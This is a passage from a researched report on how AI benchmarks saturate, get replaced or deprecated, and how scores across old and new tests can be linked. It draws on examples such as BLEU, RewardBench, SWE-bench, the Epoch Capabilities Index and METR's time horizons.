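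It is harder to explain why some benchmarks fall out of use within a year or two while others, such as MMLU, released in 2020, stay in use much longer.

### Ceilings and successors

When a test is a set of questions with an answer key, researchers can see when models are close to the maximum score. For example, once the best reward models passed 95% on RewardBench, there was clearly little room left for improvement. With BLEU, even excellent translations score far below the maximum, so translation researchers can't tell from the scores when the metric has stopped being useful.

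Saturation explains when Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard and why CAIS began tracking SWE-Bench Pro, but not which saturated tests stay in use. Anthropic planned to drop GPQA Diamond but kept SWE-bench Verified, even though its best model scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified. San Joaquin and colleagues use MMLU as an example of saturation, yet companies still featured it widely in 2025.

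It also matters whether someone can issue a successor. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical life of a benchmark. After its release, it either attracts users or falls out of use. If it attracts users, researchers compete on it until they consider the task solved or can make no more meaningful progress. Its makers or another team then often publish a new version. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, got a second version this way, and another team proposed QMNIST as a larger and more accurate replacement for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

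RewardBench follows this pattern, since members of the original team helped make RewardBench 2. Nobody can retire BLEU in the same way, because it is a published formula that anyone can keep using. WMT's organisers could remove it only from their own rankings.

People other than a test's owner can create its successor, as with RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The older test may also stay in use after a successor appears, as the original RewardBench did.

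### The cost of rerunning old systems

A new test is much more useful when it comes with scores for existing systems. These scores are easy to produce for reward models, because many are free to download and scoring a few thousand answers takes far less computing power than training. Readers of the RewardBench 2 paper could compare dozens of models straight away.

San Joaquin and colleagues make this point more generally. Replacing a training dataset means retraining every model, but today's leading models usually need no special training for a new test, so researchers can immediately run it on the models they evaluated with the old one.

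Machine translation researchers often had only the published BLEU scores of earlier systems. To score those systems with another metric, they had to rebuild them. The effort required helped keep BLEU in use.

Rerunning tests on recent models can also be expensive. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Baack and colleagues note that benchmarks with regularly updated questions have a similar drawback, because someone has to retest older models after each update to keep the scores comparable.

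### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers can keep a test in use by asking for it, because authors learn to choose the tests that reviewers expect. Dehghani and colleagues write that every machine-learning researcher eventually gets a review complaining that "the method was not evaluated on X or Y dataset".

Their main example is GLUE, a set of eight language tasks from 2018. They found that every paper with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models reported GLUE scores. The test was therefore standard among successful papers, but they didn't examine rejected or little-cited papers, so we can't tell whether leaving GLUE out would have hurt a paper.

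The choice of test can decide which method looks best. Dehghani and colleagues took about 55 language models with scores on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and ranked them by their average score on every possible selection of its eight tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different orders for the top three. They call this dependence on the choice of tasks a "benchmark lottery".

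Seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to judge how two pieces of text are related, which favours models that can compare the texts directly. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other designs.

A long-lived test also becomes harder for newcomers. Researchers working on GLUE built up a list of training steps, known as "standard GLUE tricks", that a new model needed to match the leaders. A method that could not use them started at a disadvantage, even if the idea behind it was better. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) examined about 2,000 results on 25 popular tests and found that long-term collaborations, mostly between universities and large technology companies, set most of the records. Experience with a test may be one reason, although these groups also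 have more money and computing power.

A field with no standard test has the opposite problem, because authors can pick the test that suits their method. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no agreed way to split the data or score the results. Dehghani and colleagues describe two papers that used different metrics and ranked the same methods in a different order. Five years later, *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that the average paper used about 2.9 datasets, and that a few popular datasets dominated while many others were rarely used. Datasets can therefore become popular even when researchers don't agree on how to use them.

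### Flattering scores and credit for new tests

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little reason to stop using a test their models do well on. Dropping it could disrupt a ranking they lead and cast doubt on their earlier claims.

The use of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, fits this argument. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's launch announcements came after this report. The criticism may have slowed the growth in the exam's use, but it did not stop it. The exam was new in 2025, so its use would probably have grown anyway.

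Commercial interest can also speed up turnover. When every leading model scores 95% on a test, another 95% does little to promote a new model, while a harder test gives a company a chance to show a lead. Of the benchmarks that companies featured in 2025, 71.9% were from the previous three years. This figure counts each benchmark once, however popular it was, so it better reflects how many new tests companies tried than how much they relied on them. Companies also promote their own tests, and OpenAI featured ten that it had created.

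Researchers have a different incentive, because a new test can be published as a paper. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2021) describes a common cycle in language research. One group introduces a dataset as a challenge and reports a first score, other groups soon beat it, and the field moves on to the next dataset. Schlangen points out that authors rarely explain why this counts as progress.

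This incentive has grown since BLEU's early years. Koch, Denton and colleagues wrote in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that researchers gained much less prestige from careful work on datasets than from new algorithms. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had just opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. All six general reward-model benchmarks appeared after the track opened, and it may have encouraged some of them.

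Researchers get credit for publishing new tests, which explains why there are many of them but not why people switch to them. Translation researchers, for example, published many new metrics, and their colleagues ignored most of them.

### Many new datasets, few popular ones

The gap between making tests and using them is common across AI research. Koch and colleagues measured it with data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results. The catalogue listed 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that used them in June 2021. For their main analysis, they selected 26,691 papers and grouped them into 133 research communities, each working on a task such as face recognition or image generation.

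They measured how unevenly each community used its datasets with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality. If there are n datasets and xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) because it would otherwise be too low when there are few datasets. A value of 0 then means papers used all datasets equally, and 1 means they all used the same one.

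By 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as a community with four datasets where one accounts for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of the communities, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the four-dataset example, that rise would mean the leading dataset's share grew from about 62% to 70%.

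Communities had other datasets to choose from. In the median community, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for its own task, but 57.8% of dataset use involved datasets borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, only about 7% of papers used a dataset designed for that task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use in the catalogue.

The study supports the idea that researchers gather around a few tests, but it doesn't show how long they keep using them. A community's coefficient could remain high even if it switched to a new favourite dataset every year. The trend was also weaker in language research, the field that both BLEU and reward models belong to. Language researchers borrowed fewer datasets, and the direction of their trend depended on the statistical model.

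*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used a later copy of the same catalogue to follow 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from at least three different dates. Many of the others may never have been used regularly, so benchmarks probably fail to catch on more often than they are replaced.

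Ott and colleagues recorded when new results stopped appearing for benchmarks with at least three results. Very few benchmarks stopped receiving results before 2020, but the number then rose and peaked in 2021. Some of that peak is an artefact, because the data ended in mid-2022 and some benchmarks without recent results may have received new ones later. The catalogue was also incomplete. From a sample of 365 papers, they estimated that it contained about a third of all record-setting results, so some benchmarks that looked abandoned may have had newer results that nobody entered.

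They also sorted 1,079 score histories by shape. Each history had at least five record scores over at least a year.

| Shape of the score history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

In the last group, which made up more than a fifth of the histories, scores were flat for a time and then rose sharply, perhaps because researchers had found a better method. A flat score well below the ceiling is therefore a weaker reason to retire a test than a flat score near it.

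Ott and colleagues studied what makes a dataset popular by comparing 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. The typical popular dataset appeared in 14 papers and the typical unpopular one in two. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the others. Popular datasets also tended to cover more tasks, but being part of a competition made no clear difference.

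With only 40 datasets, these are clues rather than proven causes. They fit RewardBench, which had a public leaderboard, several sections and the backing of a well-known institute. The features that helped it spread may also help explain why some researchers still use it.

More recent studies have found similar results. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that, in every field examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a 2012 driving dataset. Companies' choices are more spread out. Baack and colleagues found that the most common benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed, and the tenth most common in only 24.5%.

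### Seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark

None of these pressures depends on whether a test still works. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose seven criteria for deciding when to deprecate a benchmark, fully or in part.

| Criterion | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | models score near the ceiling on MMLU | none specified |
| Contamination | models have memorised the answers | often partial: remove leaked items or vary them |
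| Statistical bias | most items in a test for anomalies are normal, so always answering "normal" scores well | often partial: rebalance the items |
| High annotation error rate | one analysis found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it checked | partial or full, depending on the number of errors |
| Task obsolescence | a reasoning benchmark gives unscrambling letters as much weight as causal reasoning | usually full |
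| Invalidated assumptions | a test asks for one fact hidden in a long text, but real users need several facts combined | usually full |
| Semantic drift | the meaning of a label has changed since the test was made | none specified |

The procedure has three phases. In *assessment*, the benchmark's makers or an outside body regularly check scores, published criticism and users' comments, then decide which parts are still valid. In *reporting*, they publish the deprecation statement, with evidence from the assessment. In *notification*, they announce the decision where the benchmark first appeared, mark the deprecation clearly in catalogues, and contact important users directly.

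San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. They compare the criteria to case law, which becomes more precise as decisions accumulate. Avoiding fixed thresholds makes sense for tests as different as a school mathematics contest and a set of programming tasks, but it leaves some cases undecided. The analysis that found so many faulty virology questions estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, and OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The criteria don't specify whether either rate is high enough for full deprecation, so two companies could accept them and still disagree about whether to report scores on these tests.

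The criteria also work better for test items than for metrics such as BLEU, which has no items to leak and no answer key to correct. The most relevant criterion is invalidated assumptions, because BLEU was designed for references from several translators, which would even out unfair penalties, and test sets now usually have only one reference. But full deprecation, the usual remedy, would go too far, because BLEU is still useful for checking whether COMET has missed an empty or wrong-language translation.

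### Withdrawn datasets and a checklist for benchmarks

The procedure builds on *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022), which found that several withdrawn datasets were still circulating. Under the framework, whoever withdraws a dataset should explain the reasons and risks, limit the harm to people who rely on it, offer an appeal, set a timetable and decide who may still have access.

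It also includes a *publication check*, which asks authors to confirm in future papers that they are not using a deprecated version (*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, 2025). Reviewers now sometimes pressure authors to use an outdated test. The check would counter this pressure, since reviewers could instead ask authors to justify using one.

Removing a dataset from its official page does little to stop people from using existing copies. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that went offline on June 2, 2019, after the *Financial Times* and independent researchers drew attention to it. The next year, people could still download the dataset and versions derived from it, and researchers still used them in publications. Koch and colleagues found that two withdrawn datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, were among the eight most used in face recognition.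 Their totals include papers from before the withdrawals, so they don't show how much researchers used the datasets afterwards.

Concerns about privacy or consent led to some of these withdrawals, including that of MS-Celeb-1M. Researchers who keep using such a dataset can harm the people in it, while those who keep using a saturated benchmark mainly mislead readers. In both cases, the owner can stop distributing the data but cannot stop researchers from using it.

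In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) divide a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They based these stages on published research and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. They recommend that makers who retire a benchmark tell its users, archive the data and code, and label it "retired".

They applied their checklist of 46 criteria, each scored 0, 5, 10 or 15, to 24 benchmarks. None of the criteria covers retirement, because the researchers could not judge how makers had retired benchmarks that were still active. They could, however, have checked whether each benchmark had a published retirement plan, which San Joaquin and colleagues recommend writing when creating the benchmark. The closest criteria are about maintenance and cover whether someone has checked the code within the past year,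 whether users can report problems, and whether there is a named contact.

### Planned succession at MLCommons and ARC Prize

Some organisations plan to replace tests before they fail. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a group of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Between rounds of testing, a committee decides which tasks to keep, add or drop. In 2025, for example, it replaced a training task based on GPT-3 with one based on the newer Llama 3.1 405B.

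MLPerf scores have no ceiling, unlike scores on a question set, because a computer can always be faster. A task instead becomes outdated when it no longer resembles the work people buy computers to do. Companies submit new results in each round, so they depend less on old scores than translation researchers do. The members have a commercial interest in which tasks are kept, but they compete with one another, which makes it harder for one company to keep a task just because its chips do well on it.

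The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, replaces its ARC-AGI tests with new versions that are easy for people and hard for current models. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment in the third version, while leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

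The second version had a similar history. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Planning a successor can shorten the time researchers spend without an informative test, but it does not make the existing test last longer.

The third version also shows why a retirement rule must specify how to run the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but nearly 30 points lower with the standard one, so whether the test looked finished depended on the setup.

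MLCommons removes tasks from future rounds, so companies can no longer enter official results for them. ARC Prize instead adds a harder version while people continue to report scores on the previous one. This keeps a longer record but lets companies advertise whichever version suits them.

### Whether written rules have changed behaviour

No study has compared how long people used outdated tests before and after a deprecation framework appeared, and the indirect evidence available is mostly discouraging. Two years after Luccioni and colleagues proposed their framework, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still described the use of deprecated datasets as "not uncommon", even in peer-reviewed papers. It recommended that the websites hosting datasets keep a permanent page for each dataset and add a standard report if its makers deprecate it, so that researchers looking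 for the data would see the warning.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and classified the code repositories of 137 (70%) as stale. Stale code is not always a fault, since a fixed test may not need frequent changes. But users of an inactive project often can't tell whether its makers consider the test finished, still valid or no longer worth using.

Dehghani and colleagues mention that a major language conference told its reviewers in 2020 not to reject a paper merely because it failed to beat the best existing score. That advice could make it safer for authors to try new methods, but it doesn't stop reviewers from asking for a familiar test.

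OpenAI's announcement about SWE-bench Verified contained much of what is recommended in the frameworks, including reasons, evidence and an alternative, but Anthropic kept reporting scores on the test. A written notice informs other companies, but they can still choose to use the test.

Decisions to retire a test have had more effect when the people making them controlled something others wanted. WMT's organisers could change the metric for their official ranking, and MLCommons can refuse results for an old task. Hugging Face could replace the benchmarks on its leaderboard for every model at once. Journals and conferences control what gets published, so they could enforce the publication check that Luccioni and colleagues proposed. Regulators could put similar pressure on companies through official deprecation lists, which a later section examines.

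## What is lost by keeping or replacing a test, and how scores can be linked

Keeping an outdated test can lead people to choose the wrong system, but replacing it prevents direct comparison between new and old scores. *Linking* recovers part of the comparison by placing scores from both tests on one scale, using models that were evaluated on both.

### Translation systems that BLEU misjudged

The best evidence of what has been lost by keeping BLEU comes from ratings that people regularly gave Microsoft's translation systems between 2018 and 2021. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) used 2.3 million of these ratings to measure how often a metric's scores and human ratings put the same system ahead. The raters knew both languages and scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the original text. They did not see a reference translation, so they had no reason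 to prefer wording close to it.

The table shows how often three metrics agreed with people about which of two systems was better.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs of systems | 1,717 pairs with a clear difference in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

In the other half of the pairs, the human ratings were too close to show which system was better, so a metric could disagree with them by chance. The second column is therefore the fairer test. In that column, BLEU scored the worse system higher 203 times (12% of cases), and COMET did so about 60 times. In half of BLEU's mistakes, the worse system led by at least 1.3 BLEU points, a margin many researchers would have trusted. BLEU did especially badly on transcripts of parliamentary debates, where it agreed with the human ratings on only 61.5% of 78 pairs, compared with 93.6% for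 COMET.

Such mistakes can lead developers to accept a system that is no better than the old one, or to reject one that people would have preferred. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) gives a way to estimate how often each happens at a given difference in scores. Even when two systems were 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, in a quarter of cases people saw no reliable difference or preferred the lower-scoring system. Developers can discover that they wrongly accepted a system when people rate it or use it, but they usually don't find out when they have wrongly rejected one.

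Kocmi and colleagues looked for indirect signs that models had been wrongly rejected. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new models to send to human raters, so a model with a lower BLEU score usually didn't reach them. The raters then compared the previous year's best in-house model, the newest in-house model and another company's system, which BLEU had played no part in selecting.

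BLEU agreed with human judgments on 90.7% of the 246 pairs that included that outside system, and COMET on 98.4%. On the 161 pairs of in-house models, BLEU agreed on 99.4% and COMET on 98.1%. BLEU may have done so well on in-house models because the data left out those it had wrongly scored low.

But on in-house models, BLEU agreed with people on only about two more pairs than COMET did. Nearly every other metric also agreed with people more often on these models, so the models may have been easier to tell apart. Only human ratings of the rejected models could settle the question. The 203 misranked pairs are firmer evidence that BLEU leads to wrong choices. People made the final decision before Microsoft released a model, so the main harm there was probably that good models were never released.

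### What researchers lose with the old test

Kocmi and colleagues advise researchers to publish their systems' translations, so that anyone can rescore them when a better metric appears. This makes it easy to replace a metric, but it doesn't help when the test items change, because the published translations don't cover the new items.

Researchers can no longer retest some old AI systems. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, updated its test tasks in January 2026, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some early ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Anyone checking a claim about a withdrawn model has only the old results.

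Researchers who replace a test also lose much of what they have learned about its faults. By the time OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, readers knew about the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and could take them into account. Developers who switched to SWE-Bench Pro got a test whose faults OpenAI did not report until its second audit, five months later.

In July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, the main place to look up old results and the catalogue used in the studies by Koch and colleagues and Ott and colleagues. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) describes it as "in effect, the Wikipedia of machine-learning research". It showed the top-scoring system for each combination of task, dataset and metric, and linked to the code. Its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, the site closed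 on July 24 or 25, and the losses included the live rankings and the interface for querying them.

CodeSOTA runs a competing catalogue, so it has an interest in making the loss look large. The original catalogue's past data are still public, as Coursera notes, and several other sites have tried to take its place. But researchers no longer add new results to one shared record. Anyone who wants to repeat Koch and colleagues' study for the years since 2025 must first collect the data, much as Baack and colleagues did from launch announcements.

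The closure did not retire any benchmark, but researchers need such a catalogue more when they replace their tests faster, because current papers stop reporting results on the older ones.

### How a new test reordered a ranking

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a Coding Agent Index that combines scores on several programming tests. Each entry pairs a language model with a program that lets it edit files and run code, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes how the company replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, in June 2026. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither model had changed.

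The latest version of the index is a simple average of three tests. If the June version worked the same way and the other two scores did not change, Codex must have scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the test it replaced.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. People wrote the problems and tests for it, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. The instructions are shorter than in SWE-Bench Pro, but a typical solution needs about 5.5 times as much code. VentureBeat reported in May that the leading models had scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, 16 points ahead of the next model.

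The flaws in SWE-Bench Pro are a good reason to trust the new ranking more, but the two tests also measure somewhat different work. DeepSWE tests whether an agent can build something large from a brief request, while SWE-Bench Pro tests whether it can follow detailed instructions. Opus 4.8 might do relatively better at following detailed instructions even on a test without flaws. Artificial Analysis publishes each test's score next to the average, so readers can look for such differences.

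The index soon changed again. Version 2.1 replaces DeepSWE with FrontierCode-AA 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. A score of 76 from June therefore means something different from a 76 on version 2.1. To find out how they relate, someone would have to run the same agents on both versions during an *overlap period*, when both tests are in use.

### How linking works

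Subtracting one score from another is no substitute for an overlap period. The drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2, for example, was larger for some models than for others. Linking instead estimates how difficult each test is. The usual formula comes from *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

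C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To get from a score s back to ability, the formula can be turned around:

C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. One model takes both tests, and a later model takes only the new one.

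| Result | ln(s / (1 − s)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first model scores 88% on the old test | 2.0 | its ability is about 2 |
| The first model scores 27% on the new test | −1.0 | the new test's difficulty is about 3 |
| The later model scores 73% on the new test | 1.0 | its ability is about 4 |

The later model never took the old test, but the formula predicts that it would score about 98% on it. Someone still using the old test would see a rise of 10 points, from 88% to 98%, and might conclude that progress had slowed. But on the linked scale, the gap between the two models is as large as the gap between the first model and one that scores 50% on the old test.

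One shared model is enough here only because the slopes were given. If the new test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2.5 and the later model's ability at 3 instead of 4. With two shared models of different ability, researchers can also estimate the slope, and more shared models reduce the effect of chance.

The shared models should also have middling scores on both tests. Going from 50% to 51% raises the estimated ability by 0.04, but going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, so a single lucky answer near the ceiling can change the estimate a lot. The same is true near zero, so the first results on ARC-AGI-3 could hardly help link it to other tests. An overlap period is most useful if it starts before the old test is saturated and continues until some models do reasonably well on the new one.

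Multiple-choice scores need to be corrected for guessing first, because the formula gives a very weak model a score of 0%. A common method is to subtract the score expected from guessing, then divide by the difference between 100% and that expected score. On a test with four choices per question, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 73% becomes (73 − 25) / 75, or 64%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

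Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has linked scores across 38 benchmarks at once. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer results, then used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together.

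Scores can be linked without any model taking both the easiest test and the hardest, because models of intermediate ability and benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two tests. GPT-2, from 2019, would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. On a scale where WinoGrande's difficulty is 0, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The strongest models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

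Epoch publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The statistical method now allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and produces a range of plausible values for each model.

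The index also helps to explain why some tests wear out sooner than others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of its benchmarks, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply, but its useful range covers about a third as much of the ability scale. A test designer may therefore have to choose between distinguishing similar models and keeping the test useful for longer.

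Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. According to the table, a model at that level should score about 91% on WeirdML and almost 100% on ARC-AGI. Neither test alone could have measured the whole rise from 130 to 174.

Researchers use the long series to study the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly improvement of leading models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. On simulated data without any acceleration, however, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI later found a speed-up in several measures of AI progress, including the ECI, which makes it less likely that the earlier finding was a false alarm. That study's main obstacle was a shortage of benchmarks that covered a wide enough range of models.

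*Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the index to measure how far the models tested in academic papers that evaluate AI were behind the best ones. It repeated the analysis with an index from Artificial Analysis, which covered 55% of its 18,574 papers, and two of its main results had the same direction. Studies like this need a common scale because the papers they examine use many different tests and models.

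### Sparse data, selective reporting and contamination

Scores from two indexes may not be comparable even when the indexes use the same formula. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. *Epoch AI*, a profile of Epoch on another website, explains that too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores don't match the public index. A model that scores 170 on one index could score differently on the other.

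New benchmarks often have too few useful results because most models still score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think that this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. This uncertainty is greatest just after a replacement, when researchers most need a reliable link between old and new scores.

Missing scores also cause bias if developers choose which ones to publish. A company that runs ten tests and reports the best five will look stronger than one that reports all ten, because the formula uses only the published scores. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and tries to reduce it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering.

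Contamination can distort the whole scale. In the earlier example, suppose the first model had seen some of the old test's answers and would otherwise have scored 73% instead of 88%. Its true ability would be 1, the new test's difficulty 2 and the later model's ability 3. The later model would still lead the first by two units, but it would lead an older model that had scored 50% on the old test by three units, not the four calculated from the contaminated score. Using more shared models can reduce this error only if most of them are free of contamination.

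Developers can also tune models to well-known tests without training on the answers. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models trail the leading closed ones.

Faulty items create an error in the opposite direction. The formula assumes that a strong enough model can score 100%. If faults limit an honest model to about 84%, as they seem to on SWE-bench Verified, then with a slope of 1 the model's estimated ability can never be more than 1.7 units above the test's difficulty, however good the model is. Linking therefore works best after the tests are repaired or the faulty items are removed. Ho and colleagues suggest that users choose the benchmarks they trust or give those more weight.

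### Abilities that don't fit on one scale

Linking tests with a single ability score per model assumes that a more able model has a higher expected score on every test. Unless the reversal on the Coding Agent Index came from chance or faulty tasks, it contradicts this assumption, because a single score per agent could not reproduce both rankings.

Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in their data. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in scores. One was close to general ability. The other, called "Claudiness" in that analysis, was high for models good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

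A single overall score is still a useful approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted model explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. But a specialised model can get a low overall score despite being excellent in its field, so Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

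There is also disagreement about what a difference on the scale means. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense, as the Celsius scale does for temperature.

The formula itself supports the objection. With a slope of 1, it can also be written as

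expected score = exp(C) / (exp(C) + exp(D))

which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models. Someone could just as well report exp(C) as the ability. The predicted scores would be identical, but models at 2, 3 and 4 would now be at about 7, 20 and 55, and steady progress would look explosive. The ranking of models does not depend on this choice, and neither does a comparison between two models on a particular test. Claims that progress is linear or exponential do depend on it.

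A high position on the index also doesn't show how well a model does ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Linking can make old and new benchmark scores comparable, but it can't add predictive validity that the benchmarks lack.

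Old index values need a date as well, because Epoch recalculates all of them together. Adding a benchmark can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested.

### METR's time horizon

METR avoids much of the need for shared models by using human working time as its unit. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

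To calculate it, METR pays software, machine-learning and cybersecurity professionals to attempt its tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an estimate where it lacks reliable measurements. Each AI agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve is

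chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the linking formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. With a slope β of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

Epoch estimates difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people. METR can therefore add or drop tasks and still report results in hours, even if no model has taken both the old and new sets. But it has to assume that tasks that take people equally long are, on average, equally hard for AI.

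The assumption is only roughly true. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length clearly mattered. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

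METR's update in January 2026 shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Because it ran 14 models on the new set, readers can compare the estimates directly:

| Model | Time horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Time horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
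| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

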